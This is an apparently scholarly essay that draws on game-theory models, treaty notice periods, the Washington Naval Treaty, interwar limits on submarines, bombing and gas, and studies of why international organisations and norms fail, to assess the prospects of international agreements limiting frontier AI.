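An agreement to limit AI could also fail without a war, because one side hopes to win by cheating. Suppose two states each gain 3 a round by cooperating. Either can betray the other and gain 5 for one round, but then it gets only 1 a round as punishment. Keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − d) and betrayal is worth 5 + d/(1 − d), where d is again the weight on the next round. Cooperation therefore holds if d is at least 0.5.

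Now suppose that betrayal also has a probability q of producing a permanent lead worth 5 a round. If the lead doesn't materialise, the punishment follows as before. Cooperation then holds only if

d ≥ 0.5/(1 − q)

With d at 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30, and betrayal becomes more attractive as q rises:

| Probability of a permanent lead (q) | Value of betrayal at d = 0.9 | Lowest d at which cooperation holds |
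|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 21.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 28.4 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 32 | None below 1 |

At d = 0.9, cooperation fails once q exceeds about 0.44. Once q reaches 0.5, no d below 1 is enough to sustain it. A state that betrays the other then collects 5 immediately and can expect an average of 3 a round afterwards, as much as it would get by cooperating. Caring about the future normally helps cooperation, but it also makes a state value permanent dominance more.

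A temporary lead is much less tempting. Suppose betrayal is certain to produce a lead, but the other side eventually catches up and begins punishing the betrayer. At d = 0.9, cooperation survives if the betrayer collects its payoff of 5 for six rounds in total, but fails at seven.

The model leaves out a lot, including uncertainty about q. Governments would have to guess its value, and one optimistic guess could be enough to end the agreement. The model also leaves out the fear of being dominated. A government with no wish to dominate anyone might still cheat because it expects the other side to. Secrecy makes the agreement harder to keep. If a betrayal went unnoticed for two rounds, d would have to be at least 0.71 for the agreement to survive, even with no chance of a permanent lead. But AI might also make cooperation more valuable. If each side gained 4 a round instead of 3 by cooperating,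 the agreement would survive at d = 0.9 until q reached about 0.72.

The model also assumes that the winner can control what it builds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) drops this assumption and finds that states may race even when they expect the race to leave them worse off, because they expect to do even worse if their rival wins. It concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. This seems right for a pause that rests only on promises, but a pause with inspectors does change them, because a state that expects to be caught early has less chance of gaining a lasting lead by cheating.

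### Notice periods

Many arms treaties let a state leave if it gives notice, which limits its head start because the others have time to respond. Their drafters chose notice periods for technologies that changed slowly. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures how long a task an AI agent can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the recent doubling time at roughly four months. If that continued, task length would grow as follows while other states waited for a notice period to run out:

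| Treaty | Notice period | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | 1.7-fold |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | 2.8-fold |
| Paris Agreement | 12 months | 8-fold |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 24 months | 64-fold |

Task length doesn't measure military power, and the trend may not last. At the slower doubling time of about seven months that METR found for 2019 to 2025, task length would grow 1.8-fold in six months.

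Notice periods used to matter less because weapons took years to build. The United States announced in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it installed its first long-range interceptor in Alaska in July 2004. Russia had about two and a half years to prepare, although the notice period was only six months. A company can train an AI model in months, and its government could wait until the preparations were finished before giving notice.

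A state can also exploit a treaty's notice period. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. Many other parties have never recognised the withdrawal. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

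Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed the exit terms of earlier treaties and designed exit terms for an agreement to cap the computing power used to train AI. None of the treaties he reviewed includes conditions for ending it once it has achieved its purpose. His agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. (Finke gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months, but Article X says three.)

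Finke chose a four-month notice period because that is the fastest anyone has completed a large data centre for frontier AI. If a country outside the agreement starts building one, he wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. A short notice period makes a treaty easier to join, but it also makes the treaty harder to rely on, because it protects the state that leaves more than the states that stay. A government that had secretly prepared its exit would need to wait only four months, while the others would have to start from scratch.

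Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up. A party that wanted to leave might then plead a fundamental change of circumstances, which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows only if the parties didn't foresee the change. He thinks an outsider's progress could count as such a change. But a state that had signed a treaty about dangerous advances in AI would struggle to argue that it hadn't foreseen them.

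A cap on training could also become more tempting to break over time. If chips and algorithms kept improving, the gap between the models a treaty allowed and those a state could train just after leaving would widen every year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this by restricting research on better algorithms as well as training, and by banning groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s outside monitored facilities. To cheat on a large scale, a state would have to remove chips from inspectors' view or hide new ones.

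They want the United States and China to lead the agreement together. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### The end of the Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. The American and British fleets could each have five tons of battleship for every three in Japan's. The treaty stopped an expensive race, though the navies went on competing in cruisers, whose numbers it didn't limit. Any party could end the treaty for everyone by giving two years' notice, but it would stay in force until at least the end of 1936.

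Japan's navy resented the lower limit. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which lapsed two years later. A weaker treaty replaced it in 1936, but Japan refused to join. In November 1937 Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, which was nearly twice as heavy as the old treaty had allowed and entered service in December 1941. Rivals therefore had almost seven years to respond between the notice and the ship's entry into service, and both Britain and the United States started new battleships in 1937.

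Finke calls the original treaty a relative success and uses it as evidence that an agreement can work without an early exit. The precedent is weaker for AI than it looks, because battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign spies could watch. A party that cheated therefore couldn't gain a decisive lead in a few months.

Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 fits Fearon's model better than the treaty's lapse does. In 1940 the US Congress approved an enormous expansion of the navy. By late 1941 Japan's fleet was about 70% as large as America's, and Japanese planners expected that figure to fall to about 30% by 1944. An American oil embargo gave Japan another reason not to wait. Japan attacked in December, when its relative strength was near its peak.

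### A decisive lead or rapid diffusion?

How far this history applies depends on whether AI would let one country pull far ahead and stay there. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes in every area of power and to keep that position indefinitely. This is the permanent lead in the worked model.

A small lead in AI could quickly become decisive, the argument goes, if a company automates its own research, because better systems would build still better ones. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI systems can copy themselves, so a country could soon have far more of them than people. They cite an estimate that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if states don't agree to slow down.

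Those who expect diffusion answer that rivals copy, steal and catch up. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. An invention also has to be put to use. Fearon, in his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, imagines an AI system that works out how to make drone swarms extremely effective. People would still have to build the factories, train the troops and settle thousands of small disputes over how to use the drones.

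Both camps could accept the seven-month figure and still disagree about how much it matters. If task length doubles every four months, a seven-month lead means the leader's models can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long as the followers' models can. If AI research sped up until task length doubled every month, the same lead would mean tasks 128 times as long. The lead's importance also depends on whether followers would speed up too, and whether the leader could turn its advantage into weapons or economic power before they caught up. The evidence up to 2026 suggests that the models themselves diffuse, but it comes from a period when people still directed most AI research.

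*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mere belief in a decisive lead could provoke a war, just as fear of a disarming nuclear strike could. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues think that China doesn't yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, but they worry that such talk from Washington could change that. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's 1995 theory and concludes that the risk of a pre-emptive attack is significant. Fearon doubts that AI would shift power enough to justify such an attack, because nuclear retaliation would still protect a well-armed state.

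### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to deter states from seeking dominance through AI. If one state tried to build AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Each government would expect this and so wouldn't try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the position of the great powers.

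In the worked model, sabotage would reduce the chance that betrayal produces a permanent lead. If that chance were 0.6 and rivals could stop half of all attempts, it would fall to 0.3, and cooperation would hold at d = 0.9. The threat of sabotage also has an advantage over a treaty, because it doesn't require rivals to trust each other.

But rivals would have to recognise a bid for dominance in time. A missile launch is easy to identify, whereas a dangerous training run may look like an ordinary commercial one, and outsiders may not be able to see a breakthrough in algorithms. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

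Past sabotage of nuclear programmes has mostly just delayed them. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly created, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret nuclear programme. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. The United States and China do, so a strike on a data centre in either country could start a war between nuclear powers, and each might doubt that the other would take that risk.

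Karl Mueller's chapter in the RAND collection covers what a government can do when rivals might attack its AI projects. It can protect the projects, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals so that they have less reason to attack. Hiding or hardening its data centres weakens the threat of sabotage, and therefore the deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on. Threats of retaliation may fail to deter a cyberattack or an assassination that nobody can trace. Sabotage might well delay a project, but it is less likely to sustain a stable peace for decades.

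### Promising not to use a lead

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. Such a promise would have to bind the government even after AI had made it much stronger. Its leaders may also change or develop new ambitions. Audience costs would help only if they outweighed the gains from dominance, and voters might not punish a president whose broken promise seemed to benefit the country.

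Rivals are easier to reassure if they are unsure that they face a threat. Suppose China's leaders see a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy their government. The overall chance of that outcome is 12.5%. If American promises lowered the chance of such an attack to 20%, the overall chance would fall to 5%, which might be too low to justify a war. Rivals who expected to catch up would also need reassurance for only a few years.

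Fearon's 1995 article suggests a more reliable approach, in which the rising state gives away some of its new strength. In the nineteenth century, great powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. A country leading in AI could share chips or models, though this might also spread dangerous capabilities. Rendall and colleagues mention that AI itself might help states make binding commitments.

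### Would a faster arrival be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that slow progress may be more dangerous than fast progress. She thinks the worst period comes before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend to do with it. She compares it to the early nuclear age from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If AGI arrived sooner, the uncertain period before it would be shorter. AGI could then help leaders predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, making them less likely to start a war by mistake.

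Her argument depends on governments being able to observe one another's progress through published tests, computing use and similar signs. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed makes this kind of care harder. He notes that in the past AI companies sometimes held models back for many months to check them, while outside testers now often get only days or weeks.

Kreps may be right about wars that begin with a misunderstanding. But in Fearon's model of preventive war, both sides fight even though they understand each other perfectly, so removing uncertainty wouldn't prevent the war. If AGI arrived faster, it could make that problem worse by packing a large shift in power into a shorter time, unless the main rivals reached it almost together. By Patell and Guest's reasoning, uncertainty can even keep the peace, because a government that is unsure whether its rival is about to become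 dominant has less reason to attack than one that is certain.

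## Interwar limits on submarines, bombing and gas

The Washington conference that limited battleships in 1922 also tried to limit submarines. German U-boats had sunk thousands of merchant ships in the First World War, often without warning. Governments spent much of the next 14 years negotiating over submarines, the bombing of cities and poison gas, and the major powers had submarines, bombers and gas when war came in 1939. The limits on submarines failed within weeks and those on bombing within about a year, but the main European armies hardly used gas against each other. Because the same governments were fighting the same war, comparing the three can help explain why some norms hold and others don't.

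### A rule that submarines could hardly obey

By long custom, a warship could stop and search an enemy merchant ship, but could sink it only after bringing everyone on board to safety. At the Washington conference, Britain wanted to abolish submarines. The other naval powers refused, and the American delegate Elihu Root instead drafted a treaty that applied the custom to submarines. If a submarine couldn't follow the rules, it had to let the ship go, and states could punish anyone who broke the rules as if for piracy. France refused to ratify the treaty, so it never took effect, as Mallison and Mallison recount in *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 kept the rule but not the punishment. A protocol of 1936 extended the rule indefinitely, and Germany accepted it that year.

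Under the protocol, a submarine may not sink a merchant ship without first putting the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refuses to stop or actively resists a search. Lifeboats count as a place of safety only if land or another ship is near enough to keep the people in them safe in the prevailing weather.

Suppose a U-boat 500 miles from land meets a freighter with a crew of 40. To stop the freighter, the U-boat has to surface, giving up its main protection, and one shell from a hidden gun could leave it unable to dive. The freighter can also radio for help. The lifeboats aren't a place of safety so far out, and the U-boat, with about 45 men of its own, has no room for 40 more. It can't spare a crew to sail the freighter to port either, so it has to let the freighter go. Three American naval officers who observed the Nuremberg trials concluded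 in a 1946 report that the treaty "made effective submarine warfare against commerce impossible" (Navy Department Library, *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*). That suited Britain, which depended on imports and had a large surface fleet.

### Six weeks in 1939

Germany's naval regulations included the protocol when the war began. On 3 September 1939, hours after Britain declared war, a U-boat torpedoed the liner *Athenia* and killed more than 100 people. The captain had mistaken it for an armed cruiser and broken his orders, and the navy later altered the submarine's log to hide the attack.

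Germany then made more exceptions. From 24 September, U-boats could immediately attack a ship that used its radio when told to stop, and soon they could attack one that radioed when it sighted them. By 17 October they had orders to attack enemy merchant ships without warning. Passenger liners kept some protection for a few weeks longer. On 24 November Germany declared a danger zone around Britain, which neutral ships entered at their own risk.

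Germany called these steps retaliation. British merchant ships had orders to report every submarine they saw, and in late September Britain announced that it would arm them all. A freighter that reports submarines and fires on them acts much like a warship, and the protocol didn't define when a ship stopped being a merchant ship. An Italian delegate had asked for a definition at Washington, but Root thought it would only confuse a term that everyone understood.

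The German navy also hid some of what it was doing. In waters shallow enough for mines, U-boats were allowed to torpedo neutral ships without warning if nobody would see the torpedo's wake. Their captains had to falsify their logs so that Germany could blame mines for the sinkings. Germany evidently still cared enough about neutral opinion to hide these attacks, but not enough to stop them.

The United States abandoned the rule even faster. On 7 December 1941, immediately after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the navy ordered "unrestricted air and submarine warfare" against Japan. In 1922 US advisers had predicted that the American sense of fair play would bring down any administration that allowed unlimited submarine warfare, but the administration survived.

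Sailors' much older habit of rescuing people at sea was harder to suppress. In September 1942 the captain of U-156 sank the troopship *Laconia* and then heard Italian prisoners of war calling for help in the water. He ignored a standing order against rescue, took survivors aboard, and broadcast a promise not to attack any ship that came to help. His commander, Karl Dönitz, sent other submarines to join him. Four days after the sinking, an American bomber attacked U-156 while it was towing lifeboats and showing a Red Cross flag. Dönitz then forbade all U-boats to rescue survivors or even give food and water to people in lifeboats.

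### The judgment on Dönitz

Dönitz later commanded the whole German navy and briefly succeeded Hitler. At Nuremberg the Allies charged him with, among other things, waging submarine warfare in breach of the 1936 protocol. The tribunal would not convict him for attacks on armed British merchant ships. But it found that his order to sink neutral ships without warning in the danger zones violated the protocol, because the states that wrote it knew about such zones from the First World War and made no exception for them. It found that his orders not to rescue survivors also breached the protocol.

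His lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, obtained written answers from Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American fleet in the Pacific. Nimitz confirmed that American submarines had attacked merchant ships without warning and had generally not rescued survivors when this would unduly endanger the submarine or interfere with its mission. Britain had also ordered its forces in May 1940 to sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway.

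The tribunal found that Dönitz had broken the submarine rules, and it did not accept that the Allies' conduct made his lawful. But it disregarded those breaches when it sentenced him to ten years in prison. According to a trial document held by Harvard Law School, the defence had also pointed out that the 1930 treaty left out the criminal penalties proposed in 1922, but the tribunal still found him in breach.

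Mallison and Mallison criticise the tribunal's distinction between British and neutral ships. By 1940 Britain was denying its ports to neutral ships that wouldn't accept its terms, and many neutral ships sailed in Allied convoys. Their criticism is strong for ships in a convoy but weaker for ships sailing alone, because a submarine crew that fires without warning hasn't checked whom the ship is working for.

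The protocol is still law, though China never signed it. In *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"*, Harbin, a Navy lawyer, explains that the US Navy's handbook repeats the duty to rescue survivors but excuses a submarine if a rescue would put it in undue danger or prevent it from completing its mission. Harbin warns that keeping rules nobody can follow undermines respect for law. The text of the submarine rule has survived intact, but the rule has lost most of its force in practice because navies plan around it.

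### Bombing

Governments first banned bombing from the air when hardly anyone could do it. In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague prohibited dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons, or by similar new methods, for five years. The American delegate William Crozier had asked for the time limit, arguing that bombs dropped from balloons couldn't be aimed, but that a later flying machine might strike only the decisive points of a battle and so shorten wars. A second conference renewed the ban in 1907, when aeroplanes were already flying, but Germany, France, Italy, Japan and Russia didn't sign. In 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs by hand in Libya.

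Experts drafted detailed rules for air warfare at The Hague in 1922 and 1923, but governments never adopted them. A disarmament conference in 1932 considered and rejected a ban on all aerial bombing. When the Second World War began, there was still no binding treaty specifically about air attack, only the older rule against bombarding undefended towns.

Nevertheless, there was some restraint at first. On 1 September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the governments at war not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany still bombed Warsaw heavily that month. In the west, though, British bombers mostly attacked warships and dropped leaflets, and Germany refrained from bombing British cities.

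Restraint in bombing ended in stages. On 10 May 1940 German aircraft bombed the German city of Freiburg by mistake, killing 57 people, and the German government blamed the enemy. On 14 May German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam while the Dutch were negotiating the city's surrender. The next day the British cabinet allowed attacks on industry east of the Rhine. In late August German bombs fell on central London, apparently by accident. Britain bombed Berlin the following night, and on 7 September Germany began its main campaign against London.

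Inaccurate bombing also did much to weaken the limits on attacking civilians. In 1941 a British official examined photographs taken by bombers at night and found that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Bombers that couldn't hit factories could still hit cities, and in February 1942 Bomber Command received orders to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers.

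### Gas

Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and bacteria in war, but let states keep stocks of both. Many parties reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so in practice they promised only not to use gas first. The United States signed but didn't ratify until 1975.

Italy, a party to the Geneva Protocol, sprayed mustard gas from aircraft in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas repeatedly in China from 1937. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. Germany murdered enormous numbers of people in gas chambers, so the restraint in Europe applied to the battlefield and did not come from a general horror of gas.

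Britain came close to using gas. In June 1940 the head of the army, John Dill, proposed spraying it on German troops if they landed on British beaches. One of his officers, Major-General Henderson, objected that this would make some people wonder whether it mattered which side won. Dill withdrew the proposal, but Churchill soon revived it and the air force prepared to carry it out. Germany never invaded. In July 1944, with German flying bombs hitting London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gassing German cities. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate and partly because gas would slow the Allied armies in France.

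Germany had tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies hadn't discovered. In 1943 a chemist told Hitler that the Allies could probably make it too. The chemist was wrong, but his mistake gave Hitler another reason not to use tabun.

### Legro's test

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1997), in *Which norms matter?*, used these cases to ask why some norms shape behaviour and others don't. Studies of norms tended to pick ones that had worked. Legro compared success with failure, and he measured each norm's robustness by evidence from before the war, so that he wouldn't call a norm strong merely because states had obeyed it. His measure had these parts:

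- Specificity is how clearly the norm says what is and isn't allowed.
- Durability is how long the norm has existed and how well it has survived violations.
- Concordance is how widely governments accept it in treaties and public debate.

If a norm's robustness determined how well states obeyed it, the submarine rule should have held fairly well, because it was detailed and the main naval powers had accepted it. The limits on bombing should have held least well.

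Legro compared this prediction with one based on organisational culture, meaning an armed service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight. He looked for these beliefs in plans, exercises and doctrine. Culture influences what a service buys and trains for, and so what it can offer a government in a crisis. On this view, a service will press to use a method its culture favours even when a clear rule forbids it, and will resist using a method it dislikes even when that method is legal.

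| | Written rule in 1939 | What the armed services favoured | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Detailed and binding | German navy: attacks on trade. British navy: attacks on warships | Germany broke the rule within weeks. Britain was slower |
| Bombing | No specific treaty in force | British air force: bombing industry and morale. German air force: mainly supporting the army | Britain started bombing German industry in May 1940. Germany turned on London in September |
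| Gas | Short ban on use, with a widely reserved right to retaliate | Neither army wanted to rely on it | The ban largely held in Europe |

Legro found that a military's organizational culture predicted its adherence to a norm better than the norm's robustness did. Submarine warfare is the clearest case, because two navies bound by the same rules behaved differently.

### Usefulness and fear of retaliation

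Culture explains more than robustness in this comparison, but it also has to explain more than simpler accounts do. One is that states broke the rules they stood to gain from breaking. Germany could hope to starve Britain with submarines, while gas would have hampered its fast-moving army, which depended on horses. But this doesn't explain why Britain kept bombing cities at night after learning how few crews found their targets. Britain had no other way of attacking Germany directly at the time, but its air force had also spent two decades arguing that bombers could win wars.

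Japan's use of submarines is also good evidence for the role of culture. Its submarines were among the best in the world, and American supply ships crossing the Pacific were tempting targets. But the Japanese navy used submarines mainly against warships because it had always planned for a great fleet battle. The low number of freighters sunk could be mistaken for respect for the law, but some Japanese submarine crews murdered survivors.

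The American case supports the opposite conclusion. The US Navy had also trained its submarine crews mainly to attack warships, yet it ordered unrestricted warfare within hours of entering the war, apparently because the strategy's usefulness mattered more than the navy's culture.

Fear of retaliation explains very well when gas was used. Britain and Germany could each have gassed the other's cities and didn't, while Italy and Japan gassed people who couldn't respond in kind. The theory also fits Germany's submarine warfare, because the British blockade had left Germany with little ocean trade that Britain could attack in return. It explains bombing less well, since Britain and Germany could both retaliate but abandoned restraint anyway. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that the difference arose because "no gas" is a rule both sides can easily recognize, whereas a limit on bombing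 invites disputes over which targets count as military and which bombs were accidents. Fear alone may not explain why the United States didn't use gas in 1945, when Japan could barely have retaliated and gas would have helped against soldiers in caves.

The evidence that culture mattered more than the wording of the rules is fairly good, but culture has a smaller advantage over fear of retaliation as an explanation. The cases are few, and culture is easier to identify once the outcome is known. The German air force is an awkward case for the cultural explanation, because it favoured supporting the army but was bombing London night after night within a year.

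### When a technology strengthened a norm

Goddard and Larkin (2023), in *The most humane of all weapons*, describe a new weapon that helped a norm take hold rather than threatening it. They argue that the US air force committed to precision bombing before the norm of discrimination, which the law calls distinction, grew stronger. The usual account is that the stronger norm pushed the air force towards precision.

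They coded 79 newspaper and law journal articles from 1922 to 1935 for their moral arguments. In the later part of this period, opinion was split almost evenly. Opponents of strategic bombing, including army and navy officers who wanted to keep the air force subordinate, said that attacking civilians was wrong. Enthusiasts such as General Billy Mitchell replied that bombing civilians was the humane choice because it would end wars quickly or deter them.

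Then the air force acquired the B-17 bomber and the Norden bombsight, which the navy had sponsored for attacking ships. With these, its instructors could promise to cripple an enemy by hitting power stations, railways and factories. They adopted their opponents' moral language to defend the plan, and the argument for bombing civilians nearly disappeared from the American press. Some officers were sincere, but others weren't much interested in the morality. One instructor told a commission in 1934 that military targets were better because hitting them produced better results.

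The norm seems to have affected what commanders did as well as what they said. They resisted joining British attacks on cities and worried in private letters about the air force's reputation. They kept flying by day, when German fighters could find them. In one raid on Schweinfurt, the Germans shot down or damaged 198 of 291 bombers. But this is weaker evidence of moral commitment than Goddard and Larkin suggest, because many commanders also believed daylight precision bombing would win the war sooner.

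The norm that took hold was also narrower. Discrimination came to mean following a precise procedure, whether or not civilians survived. One commander calculated that hitting a set of canal locks nine times would take more than 120 bombers and 1,000 bombs. For people living nearby, this would have been much the same as an attack on the town. In March 1945 American aircraft burned much of Tokyo and killed about 100,000 people in one night, and officials still described the targets as industrial. Goddard and Larkin see a similar argument in today's case for small, accurate nuclear weapons, which could gradually weaken the nuclear taboo.

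### Replacing the people who carry a norm

In these cases, much depended on what officers had learned to regard as normal. If AI systems replace the staff who draft plans and rank options, the staff's norms will survive only if the systems have them too. Agreeing on wording in the current talks on autonomous weapons would not be enough by itself, just as it was not enough for submarines.

The change could go either way, because retraining could remove a service's preference for a forbidden method as easily as it could remove a restraint. An officer who received Dill's gas proposal thought it shameful and said so. A planning system would raise that objection only if its training had led it to.

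## Institutions after the telegraph, offshore drilling and the atomic bomb

The rules on submarines, bombing and gas are famous because of how they fared in a world war, so they are a poor guide to how often institutions fail, or why. A count of international organisations is a better guide to the failure rate. Some older cases, in which the new technology was not always a weapon, help explain the causes.

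### How often international organisations die

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, counted 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states and a permanent headquarters or secretariat. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist, after lasting 23 years on average. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 major organisations that have died since 1815, a considerably lower death rate than that of minor ones.

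Successors replaced 61 organisations, and another 40 merged with or were absorbed by existing ones. These cases, nearly half of all the organisations that ended, are closer to displacement than to collapse. Members dissolved another 58 outright and let 48 fall into disuse.

Deaths of international organisations cluster around political upheavals. In the 1940s, 29% of existing organisations died, compared with 5% in the 1980s. Organisations that do technical or scientific work, such as setting standards, tend to survive better. Of the 47 organisations that existed just before the First World War, 16 died during it or in the decade after. These included six of the ten economic organisations but only two of the 19 technical ones.

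Eilstrup-Sangiovanni recorded when and how organisations died but not why, so none of this shows what share of the deaths technology caused. In a follow-up, *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020), she tested the effects of war, economic depression and decolonisation. She mentioned technology only in a conjecture that new inventions may make some technical bodies obsolete.

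Her figures do allow a rough guess. Technical bodies made up two of the 16 deaths linked to the First World War, four of the 19 between 1939 and 1949, and three of the 16 between 1968 and 1978. If technology had made all nine obsolete and had killed nothing else, it would account for about 18% of the deaths in those periods. The true share is probably well below that, because technical bodies also die for other reasons. An organisation that standardised the names of drugs, for instance, stalled after 1914 because the war cut its funding and made travel difficult. (The guess could also be too low, since a body that managed trade in a commodity might die when someone invented a substitute, and it would count as economic.)

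Technology can also end an organisation through its effect on politics, which is much harder to measure. In 1882 European governments set up a conference to make their railways technically compatible. Because armies moved by rail, France and Germany competed for control of it. The conference was practically deadlocked after 1914 and dissolved in 1938. A researcher could reasonably attribute its failure to war, Franco-German rivalry or the railway.

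### Do norms die?

Nobody has a similar count for norms, which have no founding date or headquarters. *Why Some Norms Disappear?* (Panke and Petersohn, 2012) includes the norms against mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare among those that had died or were dying. *Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn, 2016) uses six case studies to examine when a challenge abolishes a norm and when it only narrows it. Either outcome requires challengers who are stronger than the norm's defenders. If they are, a precise norm in a changing context dies because nobody can reinterpret it to fit, while a vague norm in a stable context survives with a narrower meaning.

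Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, think this exaggerates how often norms disappear. They re-examined the mercenary and submarine norms, along with the norm against torture and the norm of declaring war, and concluded that states had modified or replaced them. In their view, norms survive many violations because they belong to larger structures of rules, and a norm dies only when the activity it governs disappears.

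Part of this disagreement is about what counts as the same norm. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) reports that assessments of a norm's strength vary widely depending on how researchers define it. To anyone relying on a norm, whether its replacement does the same job matters more than whether it counts as the same norm. Panke and Petersohn's point about precision is more useful here because it leads to a prediction that can be tested on other cases.

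### July 1914

Before the First World War, Europe's great powers often settled dangerous disputes at conferences. They wrote part of this habit into the 1899 Hague convention on the peaceful settlement of disputes, revised in 1907, in which states agreed to try mediation before going to war "as far as circumstances allow". Under one procedure, each side would choose a friendly power to negotiate on its behalf for up to 30 days. But accepting mediation didn't oblige a state to stop mobilising.

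By 1914 governments could exchange telegrams within hours, where couriers had once taken days. Railways let them assemble armies of millions in about two weeks, and the German plan used some 11,000 trains. A country that started late risked facing a fully assembled army before its own was ready.

The crisis moved very fast once it became public:

| Date, 1914 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 June | A Bosnian Serb kills the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne |
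| 23 July | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia 48 hours to accept its demands |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia, by telegram |
| 29 July | Tsar Nicholas II orders general mobilisation, then cancels it after a telegram from Kaiser Wilhelm II |
| 30 July | Nicholas orders it again |
| 31 July | Germany gives Russia 12 hours to stop |
| 1 August | Germany declares war on Russia |
| 4 August | Germany invades Belgium and Britain enters the war |

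In 1914, Britain entered the First World War 12 days after Austria-Hungary made its demands on Serbia. The Hague procedure allowed more than twice as long for mediation. The historian Stephen Kern argued in *The Culture of Time and Space* (1983) that diplomats couldn't cope with the speed of the telegraph. A.J.P. Taylor blamed the war on railway timetables in *War by Timetable* (1969).

There is some evidence for both. On 30 July the German chancellor was urging Vienna by telegram to accept mediation while the army's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, was urging it to mobilise. The Austrian foreign minister asked who was in charge in Berlin. On 1 August a telegram from London suggested that Britain might stay neutral if Germany left France alone. Wilhelm wanted to send the whole army east against Russia, and Moltke told him that it couldn't be done. (The British offer turned out to be a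 misunderstanding.)

But the general who ran Germany's military railways insisted after the war that he could have moved most of the army east. Moltke had no plan ready for this because the general staff had stopped updating its eastern plan in 1913. So the staff's decision, rather than the railways, left Wilhelm with a single option.

Governments' intentions also explain the short deadlines better than technology does. Austria-Hungary waited 25 days after the assassination to make its demands, and timed them for just after the French president had left Russia, to make it harder for France and Russia to coordinate. Germany had promised Austria-Hungary its support in early July, and on 27 July it rejected a British proposal for a conference. Germany also feared that Russia would grow stronger, which gave it a reason to fight early. Fearon uses this as an example of a commitment problem. Alliances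 explain how a dispute over Serbia spread to Belgium.

The speed of telegraphs and railways probably made the crisis harder to stop in the last week of July 1914, but it is a weak explanation for why the crisis started. The best evidence is from the winter of 1912–13, when Austria-Hungary and Russia both reinforced their forces near the border during the Balkan Wars. They had the same telegraph and much the same railways as in 1914, but ambassadors met in London for months and the great powers stayed at peace.

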